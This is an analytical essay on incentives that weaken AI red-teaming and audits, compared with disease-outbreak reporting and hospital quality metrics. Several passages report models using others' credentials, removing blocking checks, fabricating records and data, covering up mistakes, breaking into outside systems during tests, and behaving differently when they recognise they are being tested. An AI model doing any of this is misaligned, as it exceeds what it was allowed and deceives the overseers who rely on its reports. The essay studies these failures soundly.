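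Regularly replacing test questions makes it harder for a model to pass just because it has seen them before, and Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. But replacing only a few questions has little effect. If 20 of the 200 requests in the example were new, a chatbot that failed none of the old ones and 6% of the new ones would fail 0.6% overall on average. More than five sixths of the requests would have to be new before its expected failure rate exceeded 5%. The Chinese standard's monthly updates could have this weakness because they have no minimum size. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting the failure rate on new questions separately.

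New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes results from different months hard to compare. Also testing an unchanged older model on the new questions would help show whether a change in results comes from the questions or from a change in safety, provided that the older model has not trained on them either.

OpenAI finds new test cases partly by letting AI agents search for failures. The agents change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe how it responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company confirms the finding and builds a new test. If developers then train against that test, its failure rate will gradually become less informative too,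 so OpenAI has to keep searching.

New questions may still give misleading results if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, even if the developer did nothing to encourage this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found evidence from inside the model linking its awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. The effect can go either way. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a failure rate from those tests would have been too high. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which suggests such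 tests can still help compare models even when they give the wrong failure rate.

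## Who does the red teaming and what they have to gain

Several people in a company decide how hard it looks for failures. Product managers set the release date, executives approve the testing budget, engineers control access to the model, and lawyers help decide what the company publishes. Red teamers choose their attacks within those limits.

If a red team finds a serious flaw a week before release, the product manager misses a deadline, the engineers have to redo work they thought they had finished, and the executives lose revenue and perhaps a lead over a competitor. The lawyers now have a written record that the company knew about the danger. The red teamers may get credit for the finding or blame for the delay. Users may benefit most from the finding, but they have no say.

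A flaw that nobody finds often costs these people much less, because it may take years to cause harm and they may have changed jobs by then. Suppose a delay would cost a product manager a $50,000 bonus. A missed flaw has a 10% chance of coming to light while the manager is still at the company, and would then cost the manager $200,000 in lost pay. Missing the flaw therefore costs the manager $20,000 on average, which is $30,000 less than finding it late and causing a delay, even if the company stands to lose hundreds of millions from the flaw. Some employees may therefore prefer that the company not search for flaws, even when it has good financial reasons to do so.

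### What red teamers report

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Ten worked for technology companies and the others for universities or government bodies. The researchers found the first participants through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, and those participants recommended others. The first two interviews were used to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers coded the transcripts and settled their disagreements by discussion.

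Red teaming usually came at the end of development. Eleven participants said it began only after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defending engineers win to avoid trouble later.

Another participant's team was testing weather-forecasting software. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports that the team produced and thought they might work as publicity. Then the team broke in and paused the sensors connected to the AI, which exposed an architectural flaw that the defenders could not repair. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. Red teams may therefore meet the most resistance when they find the flaws that are most expensive to repair, although these can also be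 the most important to find.

Red teams were also small and often junior, which makes it hard to insist on a delay. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Some teams tested only the minimum that a regulator would check. One participant's team looked only for a fixed set of keywords in the comments that a social media company's bot wrote. Another received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot could pass such a test and still give dangerous advice without using any of the listed words. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that regulators were unlikely to single out the company while violations were common, so the company aimed to be "the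 second least" compliant.

The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. The interviews show that these pressures exist but not how common they are. Some participants described conscientious employers. A company testing a psychological therapy system, for example, arranged for counsellors to support test users in distress.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) go further in *The Watchtower Imperative*, asserting that developers design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, not to find as many failures as possible. They present no data on how developers design these evaluations. The interviews offer some support, but OpenAI builds tests around its models' past failures, which is evidence against such a general claim.

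Even when nobody discourages a red team from finding flaws, it can search in the wrong places. One participant told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws in that process, where the developers have already prepared defences. In another case, a manager told the team to avoid attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed those weaknesses, so the team would miss any that remained.

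### Paying red teams to find flaws

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to give red teams better incentives. The paper is about the evidence a developer would need to show that an AI system can't cause a catastrophe by secretly pursuing its own goals. Part of that evidence would come from a red team that tries to defeat the developer's safeguards. If the red team wants the system released early, it has a reason not to try its hardest.

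One proposal is to tie part of the red team's pay to the flaws it finds, with larger rewards for larger flaws. The rest of its pay should not depend directly on the developer's success, which might mean giving the red team no stock options. The proposal also suggests including outsiders, such as government institutes, and encouraging a culture in which people report flaws even when this harms the organisation.

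A red teamer's loss on company stock can easily exceed the bonus for reporting a flaw. If a red teamer holds $1 million of the stock and a delay would reduce its value by 2%, reporting the flaw costs them $20,000. A $5,000 bonus would not make up for that. The company could offer a larger bonus or pay its red team in cash instead of stock. Paying in cash is simpler because nobody has to estimate how each finding will affect the stock price.

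Red teamers who are paid by results might report one flaw as several or exaggerate how serious it is, so someone with no stake in the reward has to judge the findings. Payment by results also doesn't stop a company from limiting the team's time and access. For example, a company could pay generously for every flaw but give the team only two days to look.

Balesni and colleagues want different incentives for the engineers who defend the system. These engineers might own stock, so that they care about the company's long-term interests, and receive bonuses that depend on how many incidents occur over several years of real use. The company might also limit what they learn about successful attacks, so that they have to build general defences instead of blocking only the attacks they have seen. Balesni and colleagues think getting the incentives right for both teams will be difficult.

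### Time and access in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit.

Such limits matter most for rare failures, which may take thousands of tries to appear.

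Good tests have also become more expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Information about one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet by itself.

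Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on their "good side". He thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is limited. A tester who publicly complains about having only three days may not be given access next time.

METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. But they tested monitoring systems that were already in use, so they were less likely to delay a model's release than a test just before launch.

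Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues for testing models during training, because a dangerous model could cause harm before its public release. Ren and colleagues also recommend red teaming throughout development, because problems cost less to fix then.

### Deadlines and thresholds

Most of these pressures would exist without a safety threshold. Deadlines and high prices make tests harder to run, and a late finding is unwelcome when the repair is expensive. A threshold adds another pressure, because a failure that the developer could otherwise repair later or tolerate may now stop the release.

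An extra month and free tests would remove the pressure from deadlines and cost, but a developer just under a failure-rate limit could still prefer not to run another hard test. Unlike deadlines and cost, this incentive should apply only to tests that count towards the limit.

The interviews do not isolate this effect. The closest case is a participant who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup virtually. The app's early results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. But the participant did not report that the team tested less as a result, and the team was also under pressure to launch. Axios' reporting on time and access does not separate pressure to launch from pressure to meet a standard either.

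To isolate the effect of a threshold, researchers would have to compare similar teams with and without one, or the same team before and after it adopted one. They would also have to measure how hard each team searched for failures, since a team could find fewer because the product had improved. xAI's removal of its two limits in June 2026 might have allowed such a comparison, but the company had not said how many tests it ran under them.

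### Why companies disclosed failures in 2026

Companies have also searched for failures and published the results when no threshold required them to. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system, and disclosed them on 30 July. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected.

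Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed another set of records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. These records contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic could not have found by reading the original 141,000 records more carefully. The prospect of an outside review improved the search before the review had begun.

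Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is fairly good evidence that the first searches had not missed many. But the search relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that AI systems assigned to assess other models have sometimes misbehaved.

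OpenAI also began to publish such incidents. The magazine Mother Jones reports that the company promised on 16 September to investigate and report cases in which its models acted against human intentions. It disclosed six, including cases in which models covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. Mother Jones also cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from internal tests, most of them unpublished and not known to have caused harm. Outsiders can't tell how the companies chose which incidents to publish.

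Several things may have made disclosure worthwhile for Anthropic. No release depended on the number of break-ins, so finding a fourth did not push the company over a limit. Part of the blame also fell on the testing partner. SC Media reports that the testing company Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in a single test scenario. OpenAI had also disclosed an incident in a test by Irregular.

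Secrecy would also have been risky. The partner or the affected organisations might have revealed the break-ins, though this risk was probably smaller than it seems, since at least two of the organisations learned of them only from Anthropic. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides a serious problem from investors can face lawsuits. Anthropic described the break-ins in the registration statement it filed on 26 October.

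Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives another reason. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei describes a "race to the top", where one company's responsible behaviour raises standards for the whole industry. Amodei says Anthropic does several things for safety at a commercial cost, including publishing detailed reports about risks. He also mentions the company's first Mythos-class models, which it had in February 2026 but did not release generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months because of the delay. thezvi accepts that such decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

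Fear of exposure explains some other disclosures less well. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists several problems described in Anthropic's August report, including AI agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and a production run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Outsiders were unlikely to discover either, so reputation or conviction may have been a stronger motive for disclosing them.

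Anthropic also kept some control over how the failures it disclosed were interpreted. Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei replied, objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that description, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If a rule counted only alignment failures, Anthropic's first description might have excluded the break-ins.

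Ryan reports that Anthropic also temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. It had a good reason, because the tests had harmed outsiders. But until the tests resumed, Anthropic was less likely to find this kind of failure.

A company may publish its failures and still have staff who think it isn't careful enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough.

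### Testers from outside the company

An outside tester does not lose a bonus when a release is delayed, but the company may still choose who does the testing, limit what they see or edit what they publish. The table compares five testing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR, October 2026 | Apparently METR | Limited to one section of Anthropic's report | Anything, including the whole review |
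| METR's review of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Apparently METR | One section, plus other company data | Any non-public information |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Apparently METR | Unclear, but with employee-like access | Narrow redactions only |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed with OpenAI | Confidential information |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Unclear | Unclear |

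METR raises money from donors. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, which it planned to spend partly on risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that AI companies also gave it non-public access and computing credits for earlier, informal evaluations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have vetoed publication. They agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic redacted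 nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions when the company reviewed the text.

A company that allows such criticism to appear deserves some credit. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it didn't block. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and a company blocked three of the critical ones. Readers would see seven reviews, only one of them critical, and have no way to know about the other three.

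METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data, and could redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

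Readers of such a statement know that something important is missing, but they still can't check it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk were redacted, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public therefore has to rely partly on METR's word about whether a developer has crossed its own threshold.

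An outside review can also change the company's own account. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report. The second reflected changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

Anthropic has since given METR closer access. In September it arranged for METR to investigate the four break-ins over eight weeks, with an option to continue, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. It compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because a bank does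 not choose its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Even an assessor with full freedom to publish could miss a flaw outside the agreed scope. But OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss a warning from one assessor if the other three agreed.

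### Auditors who want to be hired again

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of this kind. Developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by refusing all access. But if they choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason to please them.

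Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for eight more years. A report that discloses a flaw raises the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points, which costs the auditor $2 million on average. If the auditor overlooks the flaw, there is a 5% chance that someone discovers it and the auditor loses $20 million in damages and business, an average of $1 million. The auditor is therefore $1 million better off on average if it overlooks the flaw.

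If the law allowed an auditor to work for each developer only once, the auditor could not lose renewals from that developer by writing a critical report. But each year a new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems and might find fewer flaws, at least at first. A longer contract that the developer cannot cancel would reduce this problem.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.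 They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

An evaluator that charges nothing can also depend on the companies it evaluates. METR needs companies to keep giving it access, much as a commercial auditor needs fees, and Chan's remark about staying on companies' good side applies to both. METR's critical reviews suggest that this pressure hasn't silenced it. It also has a reason to report alarming results, because they may help a nonprofit that investigates AI risks attract donors.

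## Evidence from disease testing and hospital reporting

There is little direct evidence of how safety thresholds affect AI testing, but governments have faced a similar incentive to test less for disease for decades. When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost the country in health and productivity. A government that expects such a reaction may hide an outbreak or avoid looking for one.

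### A model of outbreak reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, treat the decision as a signalling game, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. The 2007 draft sets out the steps. The government first decides how much to spend on surveillance, which affects its chance of detecting an outbreak. If it detects one, it can report it or stay silent. A report brings medical help from the World Health Organization (WHO), which makes an epidemic less likely, but it also brings trade sanctions. The government does best to report if

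S ≤ (p − p′) × Y,

where S is the cost of the sanctions, p and p′ are the chances of an epidemic without and with medical help, and Y is what an epidemic would cost the country.

In an invented example, medical help lowers the chance of an epidemic from 10% to 2%, and an epidemic would cost the country $5 billion. The help is worth $400 million, so a government that expects $600 million in sanctions for reporting an outbreak will stay silent. It also has no reason to look for outbreaks, because a country in the model can't contain one without help.

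Not all sanctions discourage reporting, however. Trading partners sometimes restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, in case it has missed or hidden an outbreak. In 2005, for instance, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries as a precaution against bird flu. If such *preemptive sanctions* already cost the country in the example $300 million, a report adds only another $300 million in losses. That is less than the help is worth, so the government will report. Surveillance also becomes worthwhile: if the chance of an outbreak is 10%, each additional percentage point of detection probability is worth $100,000 to the country, whereas before it was worth nothing.

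Better diagnostic tests can instead discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. When tests rarely miss an outbreak, trading partners find silence more reassuring and relax their preemptive sanctions. They also react more harshly to a report, because it is less likely to be a false alarm. If the sanctions after a report rose to $700 million and the preemptive ones fell to $200 million, reporting would cost $500 million more than staying silent, and the government would go back to hiding outbreaks. Malani and Laxminarayan present this only as a possibility. They think better rumours are less likely than better tests to discourage reporting, because a rumour can bring sanctions on a country that stays silent.

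A regulator that holds back untested AI systems imposes something like a preemptive sanction, because the developer then has less to lose by finding a flaw. Jailbreaks that users post online are like rumours of an outbreak. But a country suffers much of the harm from its own epidemic, whereas most of the people an AI system might harm are outside the company that built it, so the developer has less to gain from controlling the danger. A developer can also often fix a flaw without outside help, so it may gain from searching for flaws even if it never reports them, whereas a country in the model gains from searching for an outbreak only if it reports what it finds.

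### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, looked for this behaviour in the meningitis cases that African countries reported to WHO from 1966 to 2002. Two events had changed the incentives to report. An outbreak occurred during the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, and in 1988 Saudi Arabia began requiring all pilgrims to have a meningitis vaccine. The vaccine cost $55, which many pilgrims could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so reporting cases could make the pilgrimage harder for a country's citizens.

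The second event was a large epidemic in 1996, after which WHO formed a group to supply subsidised vaccine. To qualify, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed a set threshold, so it gained by exceeding the threshold rather than by staying below it.

The researchers recorded whether each country reported any cases in each year and measured how this changed from year to year. They used fixed-effects regressions, which adjust for lasting differences between countries, and limited them to 1980–2002 because they also had measles data for those years. Measles reports served as a comparison, since neither event should have affected them. The table shows the yearly change in the share of countries reporting, in percentage points, compared with the trend before 1988.

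| | After the Hajj rules (1989–1995) | After the vaccine supply (1997–2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, all countries | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles, all countries | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |
| Meningitis, countries over 1% Muslim | −5.4 | +5.3 |
| Meningitis, other countries | −2.4 | +13.5 |

The trend before 1988 was almost flat. A fall of five percentage points a year means that two or three of the 54 countries stopped reporting each year, or about 19 over the seven years. The measles changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. So was the fall in reporting among the countries with few Muslims, of which there were only six.

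The number of reported cases did not fall significantly, because outbreaks had mostly been small in the countries that stopped reporting. Reporting dropped much less in the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Saudi officials would have been unlikely to believe one of those countries if it had suddenly reported no cases. After 1996, reporting also increased more outside the belt, where countries had been able to avoid reporting cases.

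The evidence of an effect on reporting is stronger for the vaccine supply than for the Hajj rules. The fall in meningitis reporting after 1988 is only borderline significant when compared with measles reporting. Reporting had also peaked in 1987, the year of the Hajj outbreak, so some decline might have followed anyway. The vaccine requirement may have reduced meningitis itself, but Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that the worst-affected countries should then have stopped reporting too. The rise after 1996 might be due to a standard reporting method that WHO introduced at the same time, but that method should have improved reporting most inside the meningitis belt, where the increase was smaller.

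The researchers caution that this kind of study can't prove cause and effect. It also can't distinguish a country that hid its cases from one that stopped looking for them. That distinction matters for AI because a developer that hides a failure at least knows about it and may fix it.

The results still suggest that a threshold can encourage searching if the party that finds the problem gets something useful in return. Neither China's standard nor xAI's old policy offered a developer anything for exceeding the limit. Vaccine was also a good reward because a country without meningitis had little use for it, and so little reason to invent cases. A cash payment to AI developers would be easier to abuse. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) note in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* that help can also discourage prevention, because countries that can control an outbreak well have less reason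 to prevent one.

### The Omicron travel bans

South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, as soon as its national laboratory identified it, according to WHO. Two days later, the United States suspended entry for noncitizens who had recently been in South Africa or seven other countries in the region, as *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant* records. Many other governments did the same. A Georgetown University study cited in Tourism Update's *Southern Africa hit hardest by Omicron restrictions* counted 221 national travel policies against seven southern African countries within three weeks.

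In *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, compared the travel bans to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It pointed out that other countries had found Omicron in people with no recent links to southern Africa, and that the world had reacted very differently to those countries. The South China Morning Post's *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre* quotes WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, complaining that the system "disincentivises countries from alerting others".

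South Africa reported the variant anyway. But some other African countries were unwilling to share data promptly during the pandemic because they feared travel bans, according to *The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa* (Tegally, San and colleagues, 2022).

The bans also covered countries that had not found the variant. WHO noted that only two southern African countries had detected it by then. For the others, the bans worked like the preemptive sanctions in the model. Malawi, for example, was on the American list whether or not it looked for Omicron, so it had less to lose by looking. A country outside the region could still avoid attention by not sequencing its samples.

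It is debatable whether the bans did enough good to justify discouraging reports. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, a study of England, concludes that Omicron had probably spread internationally before anyone detected it, which limited what a ban on a few countries could achieve. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* finds that restrictions against new variants generally came too late to keep them out. However, *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimates that Canada's restrictions against variants may have prevented about 970,000 diagnosed cases. Suspending flights from India during the Delta wave accounted for more than 700,000 of that estimate.

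South Africa got little in return for its warning. According to *The End of the Beginning?*, patients in southern Africa were often the last to benefit from vaccines tailored to Omicron, even though those vaccines depended on data the region's scientists had shared. In the meningitis case, by contrast, the countries that reported got the vaccine.

AI developers could face the same unfairness when one jailbreak works on many companies' models. If only the company that reports the weakness has to delay its release, its competitors gain by not testing for it. A regulator could avoid this by testing every model for the weakness as soon as one company reports it. The regulator could also have companies repair or withdraw the affected models, an option governments did not have with the virus variant that South Africa reported in 2021.

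### Case counts and positive-test rates

During the pandemic, governments used both kinds of threshold to decide when to close and reopen businesses. In May 2020, Germany's federal and state governments agreed that a district should reimpose restrictions if it had more than 50 new cases per 100,000 residents within seven days. This was a count threshold because it compared cases with residents, not tests. The same month, WHO recommended that governments consider reopening only after the *positive-test rate*, the share of tests that come back positive, had stayed below 5% for at least two weeks. *Model for Mitigation of Workplace Transmission of COVID-19 Through Population-Based Testing* describes this guideline and warns that changes in testing can bias the rate.

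Testing more people could help a district meet WHO's limit but make it exceed the German one. Suppose a district of 100,000 people tests 600 residents with symptoms in a week and finds 45 cases. It meets the German limit, but its positive-test rate is 7.5%, above WHO's limit. If it also tests 600 residents without symptoms and finds 9 more cases, it has 54 cases and a positive-test rate of 4.5%. It now exceeds the German limit and meets WHO's, although the epidemic is the same.

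The extra tests lowered the positive-test rate because they were less likely to find an infection, just as easy prompts lower the failure rate in an AI test. Easy prompts have no protective benefit, but extra tests in an epidemic are useful because they find infected people who might otherwise spread the disease. Health officials therefore also used the positive-test rate to judge whether they were testing enough. *A novel benchmark for COVID-19 pandemic testing effectiveness enables the accurate prediction of intensive care admissions* criticises this double use, because a high rate can mean either that many people are infected or that too few are getting tests.

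Officials in Miami-Dade County, Florida, had to compare two waves of infection in 2020 with very different amounts of testing. According to *Lessons Learned From Miami-Dade County's COVID-19 Epidemic*, the positive-test rate peaked at similar levels in spring and summer, but the county ran up to eight times as many tests in the summer. It completed 2,074 tests on 31 March and 16,903 on 31 July. The summer wave would therefore have looked far worse than the spring wave by case count but similar by positive-test rate, and neither measure could establish how many people were infected.

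One remedy is to combine the positive-test rate and the reported case rate. *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* finds that their geometric mean, the square root of their product, approximates the prevalence of undiagnosed infection in US states fairly well. More testing tends to raise the case rate and lower the positive-test rate, so the errors partly cancel. In the German example, the extra tests raise the case rate by 20% and lower the positive-test rate by 40%, but lower the geometric mean by only about 15%.

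The formula would be hard to adapt to AI. It was fitted to data from 50 states that had the same disease and used similar tests. AI systems fail in many different ways, and each company chooses its own test prompts. An AI test also has no obvious equivalent of the population, since nobody can list every request users might make.

### States that mixed two kinds of test

In spring 2020, several US states combined the results of viral tests, which detect a current COVID-19 infection, with those of antibody tests, which detect signs of a past one. Antibody tests usually came back positive less often because people without symptoms also took them. Including them made a state appear to be testing more and lowered its positive-test rate.

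For example, suppose 5.5% of viral tests and 1.5% of antibody tests are positive. If antibody tests make up 3% of the total, as officials in Mississippi estimated for their state, the combined rate is 5.4%. If they make up 14%, as in Georgia, the combined rate is 4.9%, and the state drops below WHO's limit.

The best evidence that a state intended to improve its ranking by changing which tests it counted comes from Virginia. Clark Mercer, the governor's chief of staff, told a press conference that including antibody tests would improve the state's ranking in tests per person (Route Fifty, 2020, in an article from The Atlantic). He argued that Virginia would otherwise rank below states that included them. The reporters could not confirm that any other state did so, but within days it turned out that several did.

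Mercer's statement shows that Virginia wanted a better ranking, but it doesn't show that the state wanted a lower positive-test rate. Virginia did have a reason to want one, because the governor, Ralph Northam, had promised to loosen restrictions only after that rate had fallen for 14 days. After the press reported the practice, Virginia separated the results and Northam apologised.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national health agency, had also mixed the tests. Route Fifty's *‘How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?’* (2020) reports that the agency's website listed 10.2 million tests on a Monday in May, 15% of them positive. Later that week it listed 10.8 million, and the positive share had dropped by a percentage point. Only about 8% of the added tests were positive. Until at least 18 May, the website had stated that the figures included only viral tests.

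The CDC's explanation suggests that it combined viral and antibody test results by mistake. Smith (2020), in *CDC, states' reporting of virus test data causes confusion*, reports that the agency had collected results through an electronic system designed for other diseases. Nearly all the results were from viral tests at first, but the problem grew as antibody tests became more common. A CDC official admitted that the agency could have acted sooner. Smith also reports that the Associated Press found at least nine states that had mixed the two types of test at some point, and gives examples of officials who withheld figures.

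| Place | What officials did | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Mixed the two tests | An official said it would improve the state's ranking |
| CDC | Mixed the two tests | The agency blamed its reporting system |
| Vermont | Mixed the two tests | Officials said they had not known |
| Arizona | Used mixed results to announce reopening | No proof of intent |
| Iowa | Stopped posting daily new cases and deaths | Coincided with a push to reopen, but motive unproven |
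| Nebraska | Refused to confirm cases at particular meatpacking plants | Deliberate, but motive unproven |

Intent is hard to prove. When Arizona Governor Doug Ducey announced that restaurants and hairdressers could reopen, he showed a graph of a falling positive-test rate without disclosing that it counted antibody tests along with viral tests. The rate for viral tests alone was also falling, but less steeply. Ducey may have chosen the more flattering graph, or he may not have known that it included antibody tests.

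A company that merges its chat and agent test results can mislead readers in the same way, whether or not it means to. A rule that depends on proving bad faith would therefore miss many misleading figures. Requiring separate results for each kind of test is simpler. US laboratories already recorded which test they had used, so the states could separate the figures once they decided to.

False reassurance about an epidemic also tends not to last. Jennifer Nuzzo of Johns Hopkins University told Smith that officials who manipulate the numbers can't hide the deaths. An AI failure may take much longer to appear, particularly if triggering it requires a skilled attacker, so a company could benefit from a misleading test result for years.

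### Hospitals that find more blood clots

Hospitals can also look worse because they search harder for complications. After major surgery, some patients develop blood clots in their veins, which can be fatal if they reach the lungs. Many of these clots cause no noticeable symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which patients with serious injuries had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that the scans detected. A hospital that scans only patients with symptoms will miss most of these clots.

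American hospitals were nevertheless compared on how many clots they found. By 2013 their clot rates were public, and the government was about to base hospital payments partly on them. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, examined Medicare records of about 955,000 surgical patients from 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots, and adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk.

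| | Quarter of hospitals that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots found per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals that scanned the most ran about five times as many scans as those that scanned the least, and found 2.7 times as many clots. A public ranking based on the number of clots found would have made them appear almost three times as dangerous.

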